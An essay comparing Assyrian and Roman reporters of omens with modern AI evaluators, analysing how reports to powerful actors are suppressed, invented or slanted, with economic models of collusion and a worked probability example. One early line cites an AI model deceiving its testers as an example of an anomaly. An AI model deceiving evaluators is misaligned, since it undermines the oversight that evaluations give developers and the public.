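# Capture and distortion in bodies that report anomalies to the powerful: court astronomers and AI evaluators

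## How reports to the powerful about themselves go wrong

Some rulers, companies and governments keep people whose job is to tell them when something is wrong with their own conduct or with something they have made. Astronomers and diviners did this work at the courts of Mesopotamia and China. Evaluators of artificial intelligence (AI) now do it for AI companies and governments. A person or institution with this job is a *reporting body*. The *overseen actor* is the ruler, company or government that the reports are about. An *anomaly* is an observation that, by the rules of the time, signals something wrong or dangerous. It could be a lunar eclipse for an Assyrian king, or a test in which an AI company's model deceives the testers.

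Reports to the powerful about themselves can go wrong because the reporting body often relies for pay, access or safety on the actor it oversees. Assyria was the most powerful state in the Near East and the eastern Mediterranean in the mid-7th century BC (Radner, *The Assyrian King and His Scholars*), and its kings employed a large staff of scholars to read signs from the gods. The scholars' letters show that the king could demote any of them at any time, and that the sons of scholars posted far away often seem to have lived at court, in effect as hostages (Wilhelmi 2015, *Materiality and Reality of the Communication of Divine Will*). AI evaluators have less to fear, but they depend on developers in a similar way. Developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and researchers who probe the models risk losing that access or facing legal threats (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues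 2026, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*).

### Who wants such reports, and why

An omen is a natural event read as a message about the ruler or the state. Kings paid for reports of omens, including very bad ones, because they believed the message came early enough to act on. Maul (2007), in *Divination Culture and the Handling of the Future*, describes Mesopotamian omens as warnings more than predictions. The gods sent even bad signs out of goodwill, and people could change the gods' minds with prayer, sacrifice and incantation. Babylonian ritual texts describe a "thread of evil" that ran from the sign to the calamity, which the ritual was meant to cut. Chinese thinkers had a comparable theory. Sun (2011), in *Connecting Heaven and Man*, recounts that Dong Zhongshu, a scholar of the Former Han dynasty, taught that Heaven first sends a bad ruler disasters, then strange events to frighten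 him, and only then ruin. A king who believed either theory had good reason to want true reports, because missing a sign meant losing a chance to escape.

An AI evaluator tests a model to find out what it can do and what harm it can cause. The work includes red-teaming (deliberately trying to make the model misbehave), scoring it on standard tasks, and assessing the risks of using it in a particular field. The developer may want the results before it releases the model, and governments and the public want them to judge whether the developer's assurances are sound. For that second purpose, the evaluation has to be independent. Adan and colleagues take this to mean that evaluators can use their own judgement and publish their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the computers and access. They add that evaluators must be able to run the tests and keep repeating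 them over time. Few of the teams they examined met all these conditions. In twelve African evaluation projects, teams that designed their own tests but did not control the computing, funding and model access behind them never had more than partial independence.

### The chain from observation to action

Wilhelmi describes the path of an omen to the Assyrian king as a "sequence of transmissions of information". It has five steps: observing, recording, interpreting, delivering and acting. An astrologer watched the sky, noted what he saw, looked up its meaning in a long series of tablets and sent a report to the palace, where the king might order a ritual. An AI evaluator runs tests, logs the results, judges what they imply and hands a report to the company, which may then change the model or delay its release.

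Reports could lose information on the way to the king without any bad intent. An astrologer in the field did not have all the tablets with him, and his memory of the details could fade before he reached them. The meaning of a sign was often ambiguous. Because there were so many reports, Wilhelmi thinks they probably went to the chief astrologer, who condensed them for the king. Any of these problems could also help a dishonest person hide what he had done.

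*Suppression* means withholding or softening a true report. It usually happens at the recording or delivering step, but something similar can happen earlier, at the observing step. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes two bargains that a supervisor can strike with the supervised party, one to misreport what the supervision found and the other to stop monitoring. The second bargain leaves no false statement and no file for a later investigator to find. It matters for AI because the body that writes the tests does not always run them. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents by national AI safety institutes, Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model itself.

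*Invention*, the reverse of suppression, means reporting an anomaly or a reassuring sign that did not occur. It happens at the recording step and is easiest when nobody else was watching.

*Timing* is a distortion in delivery: the body chooses when to report so as to produce a political or commercial effect. Even an accurate warning is of no use if it arrives the day after the decision.

A *slanted reading* interprets a true observation in a way chosen to please or harm someone. In 11th-century China, a comet appeared while the minister Wang Anshi was carrying out sweeping reforms. Conservative officials who opposed the reforms blamed them for the comet and, by Sun's account, eventually persuaded the emperor to dismiss him. Anyone could confirm the comet by looking up, but further observation could not settle whether Wang's reforms had caused it.

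The last problem is *failure to heed*. A recipient heeds a report when he responds with a decision that someone can trace to it. When he doesn't, the fault is his and may have nothing to do with the quality of the report. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, models organisations whose members choose how to interpret and recall signals about their future, and so can end up in collective denial. Even an accurate and timely report has little effect in such an organisation.

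### Distortion without capture

*Distortion* is any gap between what the body observed and what its report conveys. *Capture* means that the reporting body has come to serve the interests of the actor it reports on. Distortion does not prove capture, though people often treat it as proof. Wilhelmi cites a letter in which an Assyrian scholar freely admits that he falsified the result of an extispicy (a reading of the entrails of a sacrificed sheep) under duress. He acted out of fear, and a frightened reporter may still be loyal to the purpose of his job. Conversely, a captured body can send accurate reports for years, so long as the truth happens to suit the actor it reports on.

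Fear and capture can look identical from outside because both may produce the same softened report, but they need different remedies. Protection from punishment would help a frightened reporter but do little about a captured one, who was not afraid to begin with.

### Three economic accounts

The economics of capture usually starts from Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and the regulation works mainly for the industry's benefit. One of his examples was the limits on trucks in the early 1930s, when they were taking business from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler allowed for exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards. Carrigan and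 Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. Fifty years after it was published, an assessment in ProMarket listed overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses, with the famous line about acquired regulation as the main example.

Stigler's theory needs some adjustment to fit a body that only reports. The industries he described wanted the state's power to coerce, above all to keep out new rivals, and a reporting body has no such power. It can reassure other people about the actor it oversees, but this is valuable to the actor only while the body looks independent enough to be believed. A captured reporting body therefore has a reason to keep looking independent, perhaps by publishing some minor criticism.

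A second account, Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), a working paper whose journal version followed in 1986, studies how coalitions between members of an organisation affect its efficiency. In the basic set-up, a principal employs a supervisor to watch an agent, but the supervisor and the agent can agree to misrepresent what the supervisor found. Tirole concludes that coalitions may considerably reduce both supervisory effort and communication within the hierarchy. The agent will offer the supervisor up to what silence is worth to him, so the principal has to make an honest report worth at least as much to the supervisor. A large company facing a costly delay can offer more than most salaries, and it could offer future contracts or continued access instead of money.

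In the third account, reports go wrong without a bribe. Prendergast (1993) shows in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* that workers have an incentive to conform to their supervisor's opinion whenever the supervisor uses his own judgement to measure their performance. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, restates the model simply. A boss wants to know some number X. An employee can work to get an estimate S, and the boss already has a rougher estimate B. If nobody will ever learn more about X, the boss can reward the employee only for how close the reported S is to B. Suppose that B is 50 and the employee's work points to 80. An employee who knows B does best to report 50, so the boss only gets his own estimate back.

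The condition about never learning more matters most, and omens meet it almost perfectly. If nothing happened after the astrologer announced danger and the king performed the ritual, nobody could tell whether the ritual had worked or there had never been any danger. AI evaluation sometimes comes close to this. When a company fixes a fault before release, nobody finds out how much harm the fault would have done.

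In Prendergast's model, a firm may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, argue that the firm doesn't have to choose, because well-designed "integrity contracts" can get workers both to make an effort and to tell the truth. If they are right, yes-men result from poor contracts. But the boss writes the contract, and has to want the truth enough to write a good one. The blog post gives a reason to doubt that bosses do. A boss who wanted independent estimates would hide his own view until the last moment, whereas real bosses with yes-men tend to make their views well known. One explanation in the post is that these bosses are themselves judged by whether their subordinates agree with them, either by their own bosses or, in a chief executive's case, by investors and customers.

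### When the overseen actor receives the report

In Tirole's three-party hierarchy, the supervisor and the agent deceive the principal. A court astronomer's hierarchy had only two parties, because the king employed him, received his reports and was the subject of them. Bribery makes little sense here, since the king would be paying to deceive himself. The remaining pressure is the one Prendergast describes, in which the reporter studies what the recipient would like to hear. Even the word "capture" fits awkwardly, because by the king's own beliefs it was in his interest to hear the warning, and an astronomer who flattered him pleased him at the expense of that interest.

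Reporting to the powerful about themselves also leaves no one who can compel a response. A king can ignore bad news about himself, whereas a principal who hears bad news about an agent can discipline the agent.

In practice, these reports nearly always have a further audience. A ruler's subjects and rivals might learn of an omen, and investors and regulators might read an evaluation. The overseen actor can then consistently want candour in private and silence in public. Maul writes that large parts of Babylonian society regarded everything to do with omens as "classified". An AI company may likewise want its evaluators to find every fault but prefer that the published version mention few of them. Once there is an outside audience, the three-party structure returns, along with the collusion that Tirole analysed.

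### What silence and alarms are worth

To see how much distortion harms someone who relies on the reports, suppose an anomaly occurs in 10% of periods and the body detects 90% of anomalies. In 1,000 periods, the body then detects 90 of the 100 anomalies and misses 10. The other 900 periods have no anomaly.

An honest body reports all 90 anomalies it detects and is silent in the other 910 periods. Ten of those 910 contain an anomaly, so the body's silence lowers the chance of one from 10% to about 1.1% (10/910).

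If the body suppresses half of the anomalies it detects, it reports 45 and is silent about 55, the 10 it missed and the 45 it hid. It is then silent in 955 periods, and the chance of an anomaly after silence is 55/955, or about 5.8%. If the body suppresses everything, it is silent in all 1,000 periods, 100 of which contain an anomaly. The chance of an anomaly after silence is then 10%, the same as it would be without the body.

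Inventing anomalies makes the alarms less reliable too. If the body suppresses half of the anomalies it detects and also invents an anomaly in 20% of quiet periods, it sends 45 true reports and 180 false ones (20% of 900). Only 45 of the 225 reports, or 20%, are true.

| Conduct of the body | Reports per 1,000 periods | Chance of an anomaly after a report | Chance of an anomaly after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
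| Honest | 90 | 100% | 1.1% |
| Suppresses half | 45 | 100% | 5.8% |
| Suppresses all | 0 | no reports | 10% |
| Suppresses half, invents in 20% of quiet periods | 225 | 20% | 7.1% |

The same steps work for other numbers. In the formulas below, *p* is the prior chance of an anomaly, *d* is the detection rate, *s* is the share of detected anomalies that the body suppresses, and *f* is the share of quiet periods in which it invents an anomaly. If the body reports an anomaly, the chance that there is a real one is *pd*(1 − *s*) / [*pd*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]. If it reports nothing, the chance is *p*[1 − *d*(1 − *s*)] / {*p*[1 − *d*(1 − *s*)] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)}.

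These figures assume that the recipient knows how the body behaves, and usually he does not. A king who believes a half-suppressing body is honest will put the risk after silence at 1.1% when it is really 5.8%. He receives 45 reports where an honest body would have sent 90, but unless he already knows how often anomalies occur, he cannot tell this from a quieter reign. To find out, he needs a *back-check*, a second measurement of the same thing made to test the first reporter. Assyrian kings did give the same task to more than one scholar, although Wilhelmi thinks the scholars may have compared their reports before sending them.

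## Assyria: scholars who read the sky for the king

Esarhaddon ruled Assyria from 680 to 669 BC, and his son Ashurbanipal succeeded him. Both kept scholars who watched for signs from the gods and reported them to the king on clay tablets. Some 1,300 of these letters and reports survive from the royal archives of Nineveh. Radner finds that the advice in them usually directly influenced the king's political actions. The standard edition is the State Archives of Assyria (SAA) series. Volume 10 contains the scholars' letters, so SAA 10 109 is letter 109 in that volume.

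### The scholars and their jobs

A list of court experts from shortly after 671 BC has 45 entries. Seven are astrologers, nine exorcists, five diviners, nine physicians and six lamenters. Another three are men who read the flight of birds, an art from Syria and Anatolia. The last six are Egyptian specialists, who seem to have joined the court only after Esarhaddon invaded Egypt.

Eleanor Robson's *Assyrian scholarly professions*, a page on the cuneiform text website Oracc, explains what most of these people did. Astrologers interpreted events in the sky and on the ground. Diviners, also called haruspices, put yes-or-no questions to the gods and found the answers in the entrails of a sacrificed animal. Their main task was to confirm or refute the advice, rumours and prophecies that reached the king, so the court had diviners to test the alarms that astrologers raised. Exorcists protected the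 king with purification rituals, and lamenters did penance on his behalf after a bad sign.

The king's senior scholar headed this inner circle. Nabu-zeru-lešir held the post under Esarhaddon and was followed by his son Issar-šumu-ereš. Their family traced its descent from the first man to hold the office, about two centuries earlier. Another member of the family, Adad-šumu-uṣur, was chief exorcist. Outside the circle, scholars in many cities of central Assyria and northern Babylonia sent in reports, probably as a sideline to other scholarly work. They had less access to the king, but also fewer ties to the senior scholar's family.

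### How they built a report

A typical report gave an observation, the omen that applied to it, and sometimes advice. One astrologer wrote that a halo had surrounded the moon the night before, with Jupiter and Scorpio inside it. For Jupiter, he quoted omens that the king of Akkad (Babylonia) would be besieged and cattle would be slaughtered. Another report recorded Jupiter's entry into Taurus, with an omen that the land's good fortune would pass away and advice to the king to keep out of the storm wind. Both reports are among the 1904 translations in Ancient History Sourcebook's *The Reports of the Magicians & Astrologers of Nineveh & Babylon*.

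Astrologers took these omens from standard collections, and any colleague with the same tablets could look them up. This limited how far a writer could distort the meaning of a sign, though he could still choose which omens to quote. The omens for Scorpio inside the halo were that men would marry princesses, or that lions would die and traffic in the land would suffer. This astrologer reported both the princesses and the siege to the king, though a flatterer could have left out the siege.

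Other reports were just as blunt. After an earthquake in the month of Tebet, the chief astrologer quoted an omen that the prince's palace would fall into ruins. Apla, reporting on another earthquake, quoted an omen that the king's land would revolt against him. These reports suggest that the scholars did not only tell the king what he wanted to hear.

Some letters went well beyond interpreting signs. In SAA 10 111 (translated in full in Nissinen 2003, *Prophets and Prophecy in the Ancient Near East*), the Babylonian scholar Bel-ušezib quotes an omen that the enemy's main army will fall, then discusses Esarhaddon's planned invasion of Mannea, a kingdom in north-western Iran. But he admits that he doesn't properly know conditions there, tells the king to consult someone who does, and leaves the decision to the king. The admission was useful to the king, and it also gave Bel-ušezib some protection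 from blame if the campaign failed.

### Checking an observation

Many people in different places could watch the same sky, so the king could check one observer against another. When clouds kept the scholars around Esarhaddon from telling whether an eclipse had happened, Bel-ušezib urged him to write to Assur, Babylon, Nippur, Uruk and Borsippa, in case someone there had seen it. Archaeology's *Ancient Academia* (2020) quotes Bel-ušezib's letter as an example of scholars collaborating across cities.

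If clouds hid the sky over each of these five cities half the time, and the weather in each was independent of the others, all five would miss only one eclipse in 32. The real figure must have been worse, because Borsippa is less than 20 kilometres from Babylon and usually would have had the same clouds. Distance also made collusion harder. Two observatories in the capital of Song China later copied each other's results, but observers in Assur and Uruk, about 500 kilometres apart, would have struggled to do the same before the king's messenger arrived.

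The king could also have other cities check a report he doubted. Baba-šumu-iddina, a scholar in Kalhu, sent two letters claiming to have seen a lunar eclipse despite cloud (SAA 10 134–135). Oracc tentatively connects these with a letter urging the king to have a report from Kalhu checked in Assur and Arbela (SAA 10 151). If the connection is right, this was a full back-check of Baba-šumu-iddina's claim.

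Rival scholars did some of the checking without being asked. Around 669 BC, an astrologer reported that Venus was visible, and two of the court's leading scholars wrote to Esarhaddon to say that it was not. Nabû-ahhe-eriba called the man "a vile man, an ignoramus, a cheat". Balasî, who tutored the crown prince, wrote that the astrologer did not understand the difference between Mercury and Venus. Balasî blamed ignorance, while Nabû-ahhe-eriba also alleged fraud. The false report alone could not show whether there had been fraud.

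This kind of criticism did the king no harm, and it gave observers a reason to be more careful. But the critics were insiders whom the king listened to, and an outsider who had seen something real but unlikely might have kept quiet to avoid the same treatment.

Sometimes the king asked his scholars directly whether they were telling him the truth. In a damaged letter, Oracc's *SAA 10 265. Giving the Best Possible Advice to the King*, the exorcist Marduk-šakin-šumi repeats the king's question, "Is this the truth?" He answers by calling on the gods Bel and Nabû to punish anyone who is dishonest with the king. A liar who believed in those gods would have risked their punishment by writing this.

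### Pleading and reassurance

The scholars had strong reasons to please the king. A man named Tabia sent an omen that Akkad would be devastated, and on the same tablet he begged the king not to abandon him. He wrote that he was hungry and that the king had set him to making bricks. He reported the terrible omen even though he needed the king's help, so dependence on the king did not always lead to flattery.

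The exorcist Urad-Gula wrote a much longer plea to Ashurbanipal (SAA 10 294). Under the king's father, he wrote, he had received leftovers from the royal table, now and then a mule or an ox, and a mina or two of silver a year. Now his two draught animals were dead, and he had walked to Arbela three times without finding anyone to bring him before the king. He asked for at least a donkey. He stressed that he had kept his master's private affairs to himself and taught the palace servants submission, toil and fear of the palace. In Nissinen's translation he also calls himself "a son of a poor man", yet History Today's *The Stylus is Mightier than the Sword* describes his family as dominating the king's scholarly entourage. Evidently a scholar who wanted something could distort even facts that the court could easily check.

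Scholars often reassured the king when they reported bad signs. In the letter about the clouded eclipse, Bel-ušezib explained that the gods had covered the sky over the city where the king lived, so the eclipse was not directed against him or his country and he should rejoice. But if an unseen eclipse was harmless to the king, there was little need to ask five cities about it, or to perform the protective ritual that Bel-ušezib also recommended. Perhaps he offered both comfort and precaution so that he would be right whatever happened.

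A reassuring reading could still be an honest one. The omen tradition linked different months and different parts of the moon to different countries, so an eclipse could be bad for one land and harmless to another. When the astrologer Irašši-ilu predicted an eclipse that would be evil for Elam and the West but lucky for the king, he may only have been applying the rules. Showing that he slanted his readings would require evidence that he dropped the same rules when they went against the king.

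In private, the king sometimes received unwelcome answers. Esarhaddon was often ill, with fevers, vomiting and a rash that covered much of his face. He kept asking why his physician did not identify the disease and find a cure, and the physician answered that the symptoms could not be classified (SAA 10 315). Radner argues in *The Trials of Esarhaddon* that the court had to hide the illness from the public because Assyrians saw illness as divine punishment.

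The king's public inscriptions were much more cheerful than his letters. An inscription about Esarhaddon's accession describes how favourable appearances of Venus and Mars, encouraging prophecies and good dreams gave him confidence. The Venus sign was real, since modern scholars can date the planet's movements. But the passage includes no bad signs.

### The pact to hide bad signs

The clearest account of suppression is SAA 10 109, also by Bel-ušezib. He tells Esarhaddon that during the reign of Sennacherib, Esarhaddon's father, a man called Kalbu made a pact with the scribes and haruspices without Sennacherib's knowledge. If a bad sign occurred, they would tell the king only that there had been an "obscure" sign. Kalbu then censored their reports one after another.

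This was cleverer than silence because a report of an obscure sign could accurately describe what had happened in the sky, and a second observer in another city would have confirmed it. Only the claim that nobody knew what the sign meant was false. To catch that, the king needed someone else who knew the omens or a diviner to ask the gods, and the pact included both professions. Kalbu may also have headed the reporting system he was corrupting, since the list of senior scholars under Sennacherib includes a man of that name.

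According to Bel-ušezib, the pact ended when a demon appeared and the king threatened to punish the scholars if they hid another bad sign. From then on, he says, they reported every sign. He cites Sennacherib's survival on the throne as evidence, which is odd because two of Sennacherib's sons murdered him in 681 BC.

Bel-ušezib was a self-interested witness. In the same letter he complains that Esarhaddon has summoned prophets and prophetesses but not him, although he foretold Esarhaddon's kingship. He also wants a return on the silver and gifts he has given over twenty years. He then accuses the scholars of Esarhaddon's own reign of disregarding signs too, an accusation that would have helped him replace them.

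Bel-ušezib accused others of hiding bad signs, but his own handling of an omen also gives some reason for caution. As proof of his prediction, he quoted a text about a king's son living in a frontier city. In the full version, as Nissinen reconstructs it, the son rebels against his father but fails to take the throne, and "a son of nobody" takes it instead and restores the temples. Bel-ušezib left out the failed rebellion, which made the omen suit Esarhaddon, who had come from exile in the west to take the throne. However, the tablet is damaged, and Bel-ušezib may have expected the court's experts to know the rest.

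This makes the pact plausible but not proven. Bel-ušezib had something to gain from the accusation, but he may still have told the truth, and he took a risk by describing events that older courtiers would have remembered.

### Separating the diviners

A text that modern editors call the Sin of Sargon (SAA 3 33) describes a defence against this kind of pact. Sennacherib's father, Sargon II, died in battle in 705 BC and never received a proper burial. In the text, Sennacherib wants to know which sin caused this. He divides the haruspices into groups, keeps the groups from meeting or speaking to one another, and asks each whether Sargon had honoured Assyria's gods above those of Babylonia. They all answer yes.

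Agreement between groups of diviners who could not confer was some evidence, because if their answers were no better than coin tosses, three groups would all say yes only one time in eight, and four groups one time in sixteen. But the king's question included the answer he suspected, and every group heard it. So although separating the groups stopped them from agreeing on a lie, each diviner could still guess what the king wanted to hear.

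The story may not be true either. Historians usually date the text to Esarhaddon's reign, after Sennacherib's death. Esarhaddon was rebuilding Babylon, which Sennacherib had destroyed in 689 BC, so a story in which Sennacherib learns to respect Babylonia's gods was politically convenient. It does at least show that someone at the Assyrian court understood why a king should keep his experts apart.

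Oracc describes teams of diviners working in isolation from members of the court who might influence them. This could make them dependent on whoever decided when they could leave. In Oracc's *SAA 10 176. A Moment’s Relief, Please*, three diviners ask the king to order a man named Sasî to release them, because they have rites to perform and nobody will let them go. They do not explain why he was holding them.

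### The oath of 672 BC

Esarhaddon's father had failed to notice the plot that killed him, and Esarhaddon trusted few people. He regularly had diviners ask the gods whether particular courtiers, officials or relatives meant him harm. Ashurbanipal did the same. In one query, Oracc's *SAA 04 301. Will Sin-tabni-uṣur Side with Šamaš-šumu-ukin?*, his diviners ask whether Sin-tabni-uṣur will turn against the king and join the king's brother.

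In 672 BC Esarhaddon named Ashurbanipal as his heir and made the whole empire swear an oath to uphold the choice. The oath required anyone who heard an evil word against Ashurbanipal to report it, even if it came from their own brother, son or daughter. It also named prophets and any "inquirer of divine words" as possible sources. People swearing such oaths drank water that was supposed to carry the oath into their bodies. Scribes, diviners, exorcists, physicians and readers of bird flight all swore the oath to Ashurbanipal's succession (SAA 10 7).

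Rulers had used treaties to demand reports of plots since the third millennium BC. *Creating an Empire of Informers* (Tushingham 2024) argues that the scale of Assyria's demands was new. Assyria is the first well-documented case of an empire trying to make its whole population watch one another on its behalf.

This clause required scholars to report on other people, but it did not require anyone to tell the king about his own faults. A diviner who found a bad sign for Ashurbanipal had to pass it on, even though the message could sound like what the oath was meant to catch. A duty to denounce also encourages people to invent accusations. Tushingham treats the Story of Ahiqar, an ancient tale about a wrongful accusation, as a literary response to the oath.

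### Kudurru's confession

Kudurru, a Babylonian whom Esarhaddon had deported to Assyria, wrote to the king about a divination he had performed for plotters (SAA 10 179). Officials had taken him out of confinement, given him wine and told him to ask the sun god whether the chief eunuch would become king. Kudurru performed the ritual and answered yes. In the letter he swears that the reading was a fraud. He had given it because he feared the officials would kill him, and he was confessing in case the king heard about it from someone else and killed him for it. Historians usually connect the letter with a conspiracy that ended in 670 BC, when Esarhaddon executed many members of the governing elite.

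By his own account, Kudurru made up his answer under threat. He knew what his questioners wanted to hear, nobody could check what he told them, and he might have been killed for a disappointing answer.

Kudurru's confession is good evidence that he told the plotters yes, but much weaker evidence that he faked the reading. Even if he had performed the ritual honestly and the signs really had favoured the chief eunuch, he would have had a strong reason to tell Esarhaddon that he made it up, because a genuine sign in favour of a usurper was far more dangerous to everyone involved than an invented one.

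The oath may have helped expose the plot, since it made silence a crime. But Kudurru wrote his letter to the king only after he had encouraged the plotters, and he wrote it to save himself.

### The substitute king

The most serious omens, especially certain eclipses, meant that the king would die. The Assyrians responded by putting a substitute on the throne. They dressed him as the king and gave him a "queen", and the scholars transferred the bad signs to him. The real king kept out of sight for up to a hundred days, and his scholars addressed him in letters as "the farmer". At the end the substitute died, which fulfilled the omen, and the real king returned to his throne.

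This was a regular part of the senior scholars' work. Six of the 25 letters listed in Oracc's *SAA 10/Ch. 1 (Nabu-zeru-lešir and Issar-šumu-ereš, Chief Scribes)* have titles about a substitute. They deal with enthroning him, burying him, transferring evil omens to him and, in one case, a conspiracy he revealed. In another letter (SAA 10 352), Esarhaddon's agent Mar-Issar reports that a substitute named Damqî, the son of a leading temple official in the city of Akkad, died together with his queen, and that Mar-Issar's party buried and mourned them.

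The king clearly heeded the astrologer's report of an eclipse. He withdrew from public life, and someone died as a result. But when he returned, he could rule exactly as before. The ritual treated the omen as a danger to transfer from one person to another, and it did not require him to change his taxes, his wars or his treatment of his subjects.

This may be one reason Assyrian scholars could report such terrible signs. An astrologer who announced that the king would die also offered him a way to survive, without having to accuse him of anything. The drawback was that the people who interpreted the signs also ran the remedy, so the king needed them more when the omens were more alarming. Nabu-zeru-lešir and Adad-šumu-uṣur, for example, wrote jointly about both enthroning and burying a substitute.

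### What the archive leaves out

The archive is a poor guide to how often scholars hid things. Radner warns that it preserves only parts of two kings' correspondence, and only with their Assyrian and Babylonian experts. The bird readers and Egyptian specialists made up a fifth of the experts on the court list, but none of their letters survive.

The record is especially thin for Sennacherib's reign, when Kalbu supposedly organised his pact. Radner's *Royal Pen Pals* counts roughly 3,000 surviving letters of Assyrian kings and names four rulers who received or wrote them. Sennacherib is not among them, although the State Archives of Assyria series assigns some Babylonian letters to his reign. Historians therefore can't compare Bel-ušezib's accusation with a run of reports from those years. The four kings wrote only a few of the letters themselves, so it is often unclear what a king did after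 reading one.

Successful suppression is hard to find because it left no report. Historians know about the pact only because a rival scholar wanted a reward, and about the reading for the chief eunuch only because Kudurru was afraid. They can't tell from these two cases how many others there were. Modern astronomers can calculate which eclipses should have been visible from Nineveh and look for those missing from the tablets. But an eclipse might just as easily be missing because the night was cloudy or a tablet broke as because a scholar decided not to report it.

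## Rome: bad signs as a legal veto

An Assyrian king decided for himself how to respond to a terrible omen, but in the last decades of the Roman Republic a bad sign could legally stop a vote whatever the magistrate in charge thought of it. When citizens met in an assembly to pass laws or elect magistrates, someone with the right to do so could announce a bad sign to the presiding magistrate, who was then supposed to send the voters home. The Romans called this announcement *obnuntiatio*. It often came from the magistrate's political rivals, who wanted to stop him, whereas an Assyrian scholar wanted to keep his king's favour.

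### Who could announce a sign

Magistrates and augurs both had the right to report bad signs. The magistrates included the two consuls, who headed the state for a year, and the tribunes, whom the common people elected. Augurs were priests who specialised in the law of signs. Magistrates could watch the sky for signs, but at an assembly augurs could only report signs that happened to appear. Cicero, a leading politician and an augur himself, explains this difference in *Philippics*, his attacks on Mark Antony.

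A magistrate had to announce the result of his sky-watching before the assembly began, while an augur could report only signs that appeared after it had begun, according to the Latinist Jerzy Linderski, quoted in Dickinson College Commentaries. Either announcement applied only to that day.

Some rules limited who could obstruct whom. *Edict of the Consuls on Magisterial Auspices* (Johnson, Coleman-Norton and Bourne, 1961) translates an old formula by which the consuls forbade minor magistrates to watch the sky when one of the main assemblies met. But a consul could not forbid his fellow consul to watch.

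The usual sign was lightning. Romans considered lightning on the left an excellent omen for everything except an assembly. In *On Divination* (trans. William Falconer, 1923), Cicero suggests that the exception was political, made so that the leaders of the state could judge whether an election or a law was valid.

### Bibulus against Caesar

In 59 BC Julius Caesar, who was consul alongside his opponent Marcus Calpurnius Bibulus, proposed a law to distribute land. When the senator Cato held it up in the Senate with long speeches, Caesar took it straight to the people. On the day of the vote, Bibulus pushed through the crowd in the Forum to the speakers' platform. Caesar's supporters threw him off it and attacked his escort. The historian Cassius Dio writes that Bibulus had come to speak against the law, but the biographer Suetonius writes that he was announcing bad signs. The law passed, and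 the next day Bibulus failed to get the Senate to annul it.

Caesar went on to pass more laws. Bibulus eventually shut himself in his house and, according to Plutarch, stayed there for eight months. The following year he told a public meeting that he had always watched the sky while Caesar was passing his laws, which would make all of those laws invalid if the watching counted.

Suetonius adds that Bibulus kept announcing bad signs from home by edict, and many modern historians repeat this. Jyri Vaahtera (Arctos, 2022) calls it a myth. A magistrate had to watch for signs from a place that an augur had consecrated, which could not be a private house, and announce them in person. Cicero mentions Bibulus's edicts in his letters but never connects them with signs.

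Vaahtera thinks the edicts dealt with elections. An older law banned new legislation between the announcement of an election and the election itself. Bibulus could therefore block new laws by announcing the elections early and then repeatedly postponing them, as he did in July when he moved them to 18 October. In Vaahtera's view, he gave up on signs because Caesar's supporters responded to them with violence, and switched to a veto he could deliver from his house.

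The status of Caesar's laws remained in dispute for years. His side could argue that Bibulus had not announced the signs properly, and Cicero could answer that violence had prevented him. In 58 BC the tribune Clodius, who had briefly fallen out with Caesar, questioned some augurs at a public meeting. They answered that no one could lawfully hold an assembly when someone had watched the sky. This answer also cast doubt on Clodius's own office, because he had been born a patrician and had become eligible to be a tribune only through a measure passed in 59 BC. Bibulus told another meeting that Clodius had therefore never been a tribune.

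The Senate never formally asked the augurs to rule on Caesar's laws. Driediger-Murphy (2011), in *Human Will and Divine Will in Roman Divination*, argues that the rule may have been clear and that senators didn't know how to respond to Caesar's open violence. They also had a practical reason not to ask, since annulling the laws would have upset land grants, a military command and everything Clodius had done as tribune. Cicero was also careful in public, saying in his speeches only that Bibulus claimed to have watched the sky, or that people said so. But in a letter of 49 BC he wrote plainly that Caesar had passed his laws against the auspices, the official signs.

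### Did anyone have to see lightning?

No surviving source mentions a sign that Bibulus saw. The usual explanation is that the Romans openly accepted invented signs, since everyone expected a magistrate who looked for lightning to report some, and augural law let him make it up if he saw none.

Driediger-Murphy defends a theory that the scholar Mascov proposed in 1744. In this theory, a magistrate watching the sky had asked the gods a question and was waiting for the answer. An assembly held in the meantime lacked complete auspices, so it was invalid whether or not lightning appeared. This would explain why people argued about whether Bibulus had been watching at all, and not about what he had seen, and it would mean that he didn't have to lie.

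Vaahtera objects that the presiding magistrate took auspices before an assembly, so the assembly did not lack them. He also argues that the announcement was in the past tense because it meant the magistrate had received a sign. Driediger-Murphy replies that old legal Latin often used such forms without referring to the past, but neither side can prove its case.

The difference matters less for the outcome, because on either view a magistrate could block a vote even if no sign had appeared. On the usual view he could invent a sign, and on Mascov's he could choose when to start watching and when to stop. Driediger-Murphy accepts that this choice left room for manipulation.

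### Clodius's law and its limits

Early in 58 BC Clodius passed a law that changed the rules on obnuntiatio. Cicero, whom Clodius drove into exile that year, claimed that it abolished the practice. Mitchell (1986), in *The Leges Clodiae and Obnuntiatio*, points out that Cicero's own writings contradict this by describing many later uses. Historians have suggested that the law took the right away from the higher magistrates, removed it only for votes on laws, or let an assembly overrule an announcement. There is too little evidence to settle the matter.

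Another of Clodius's measures allowed votes on laws on many more days of the year. Vaahtera sees this as a response to Bibulus's trick with the elections.

Whatever its terms, the law did not protect Clodius. When he stood for aedile in 57 BC, the tribune Milo posted a notice that he would watch the sky for bad signs on every day when an assembly could meet. Milo still had to announce the signs in person each time. Cicero describes in a letter how the consul Metellus told Milo to find him in the Forum in the morning, then hurried by back routes to the voting ground at dawn. Milo caught up with him and made the announcement, and the election did not take place that day.

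Metellus tried to avoid Milo rather than dispute what he had seen, which was easier because a report took effect as soon as it was delivered. Caesar's supporters had kept a report from being delivered more brutally, by throwing Bibulus off the platform.

### Antony's prediction

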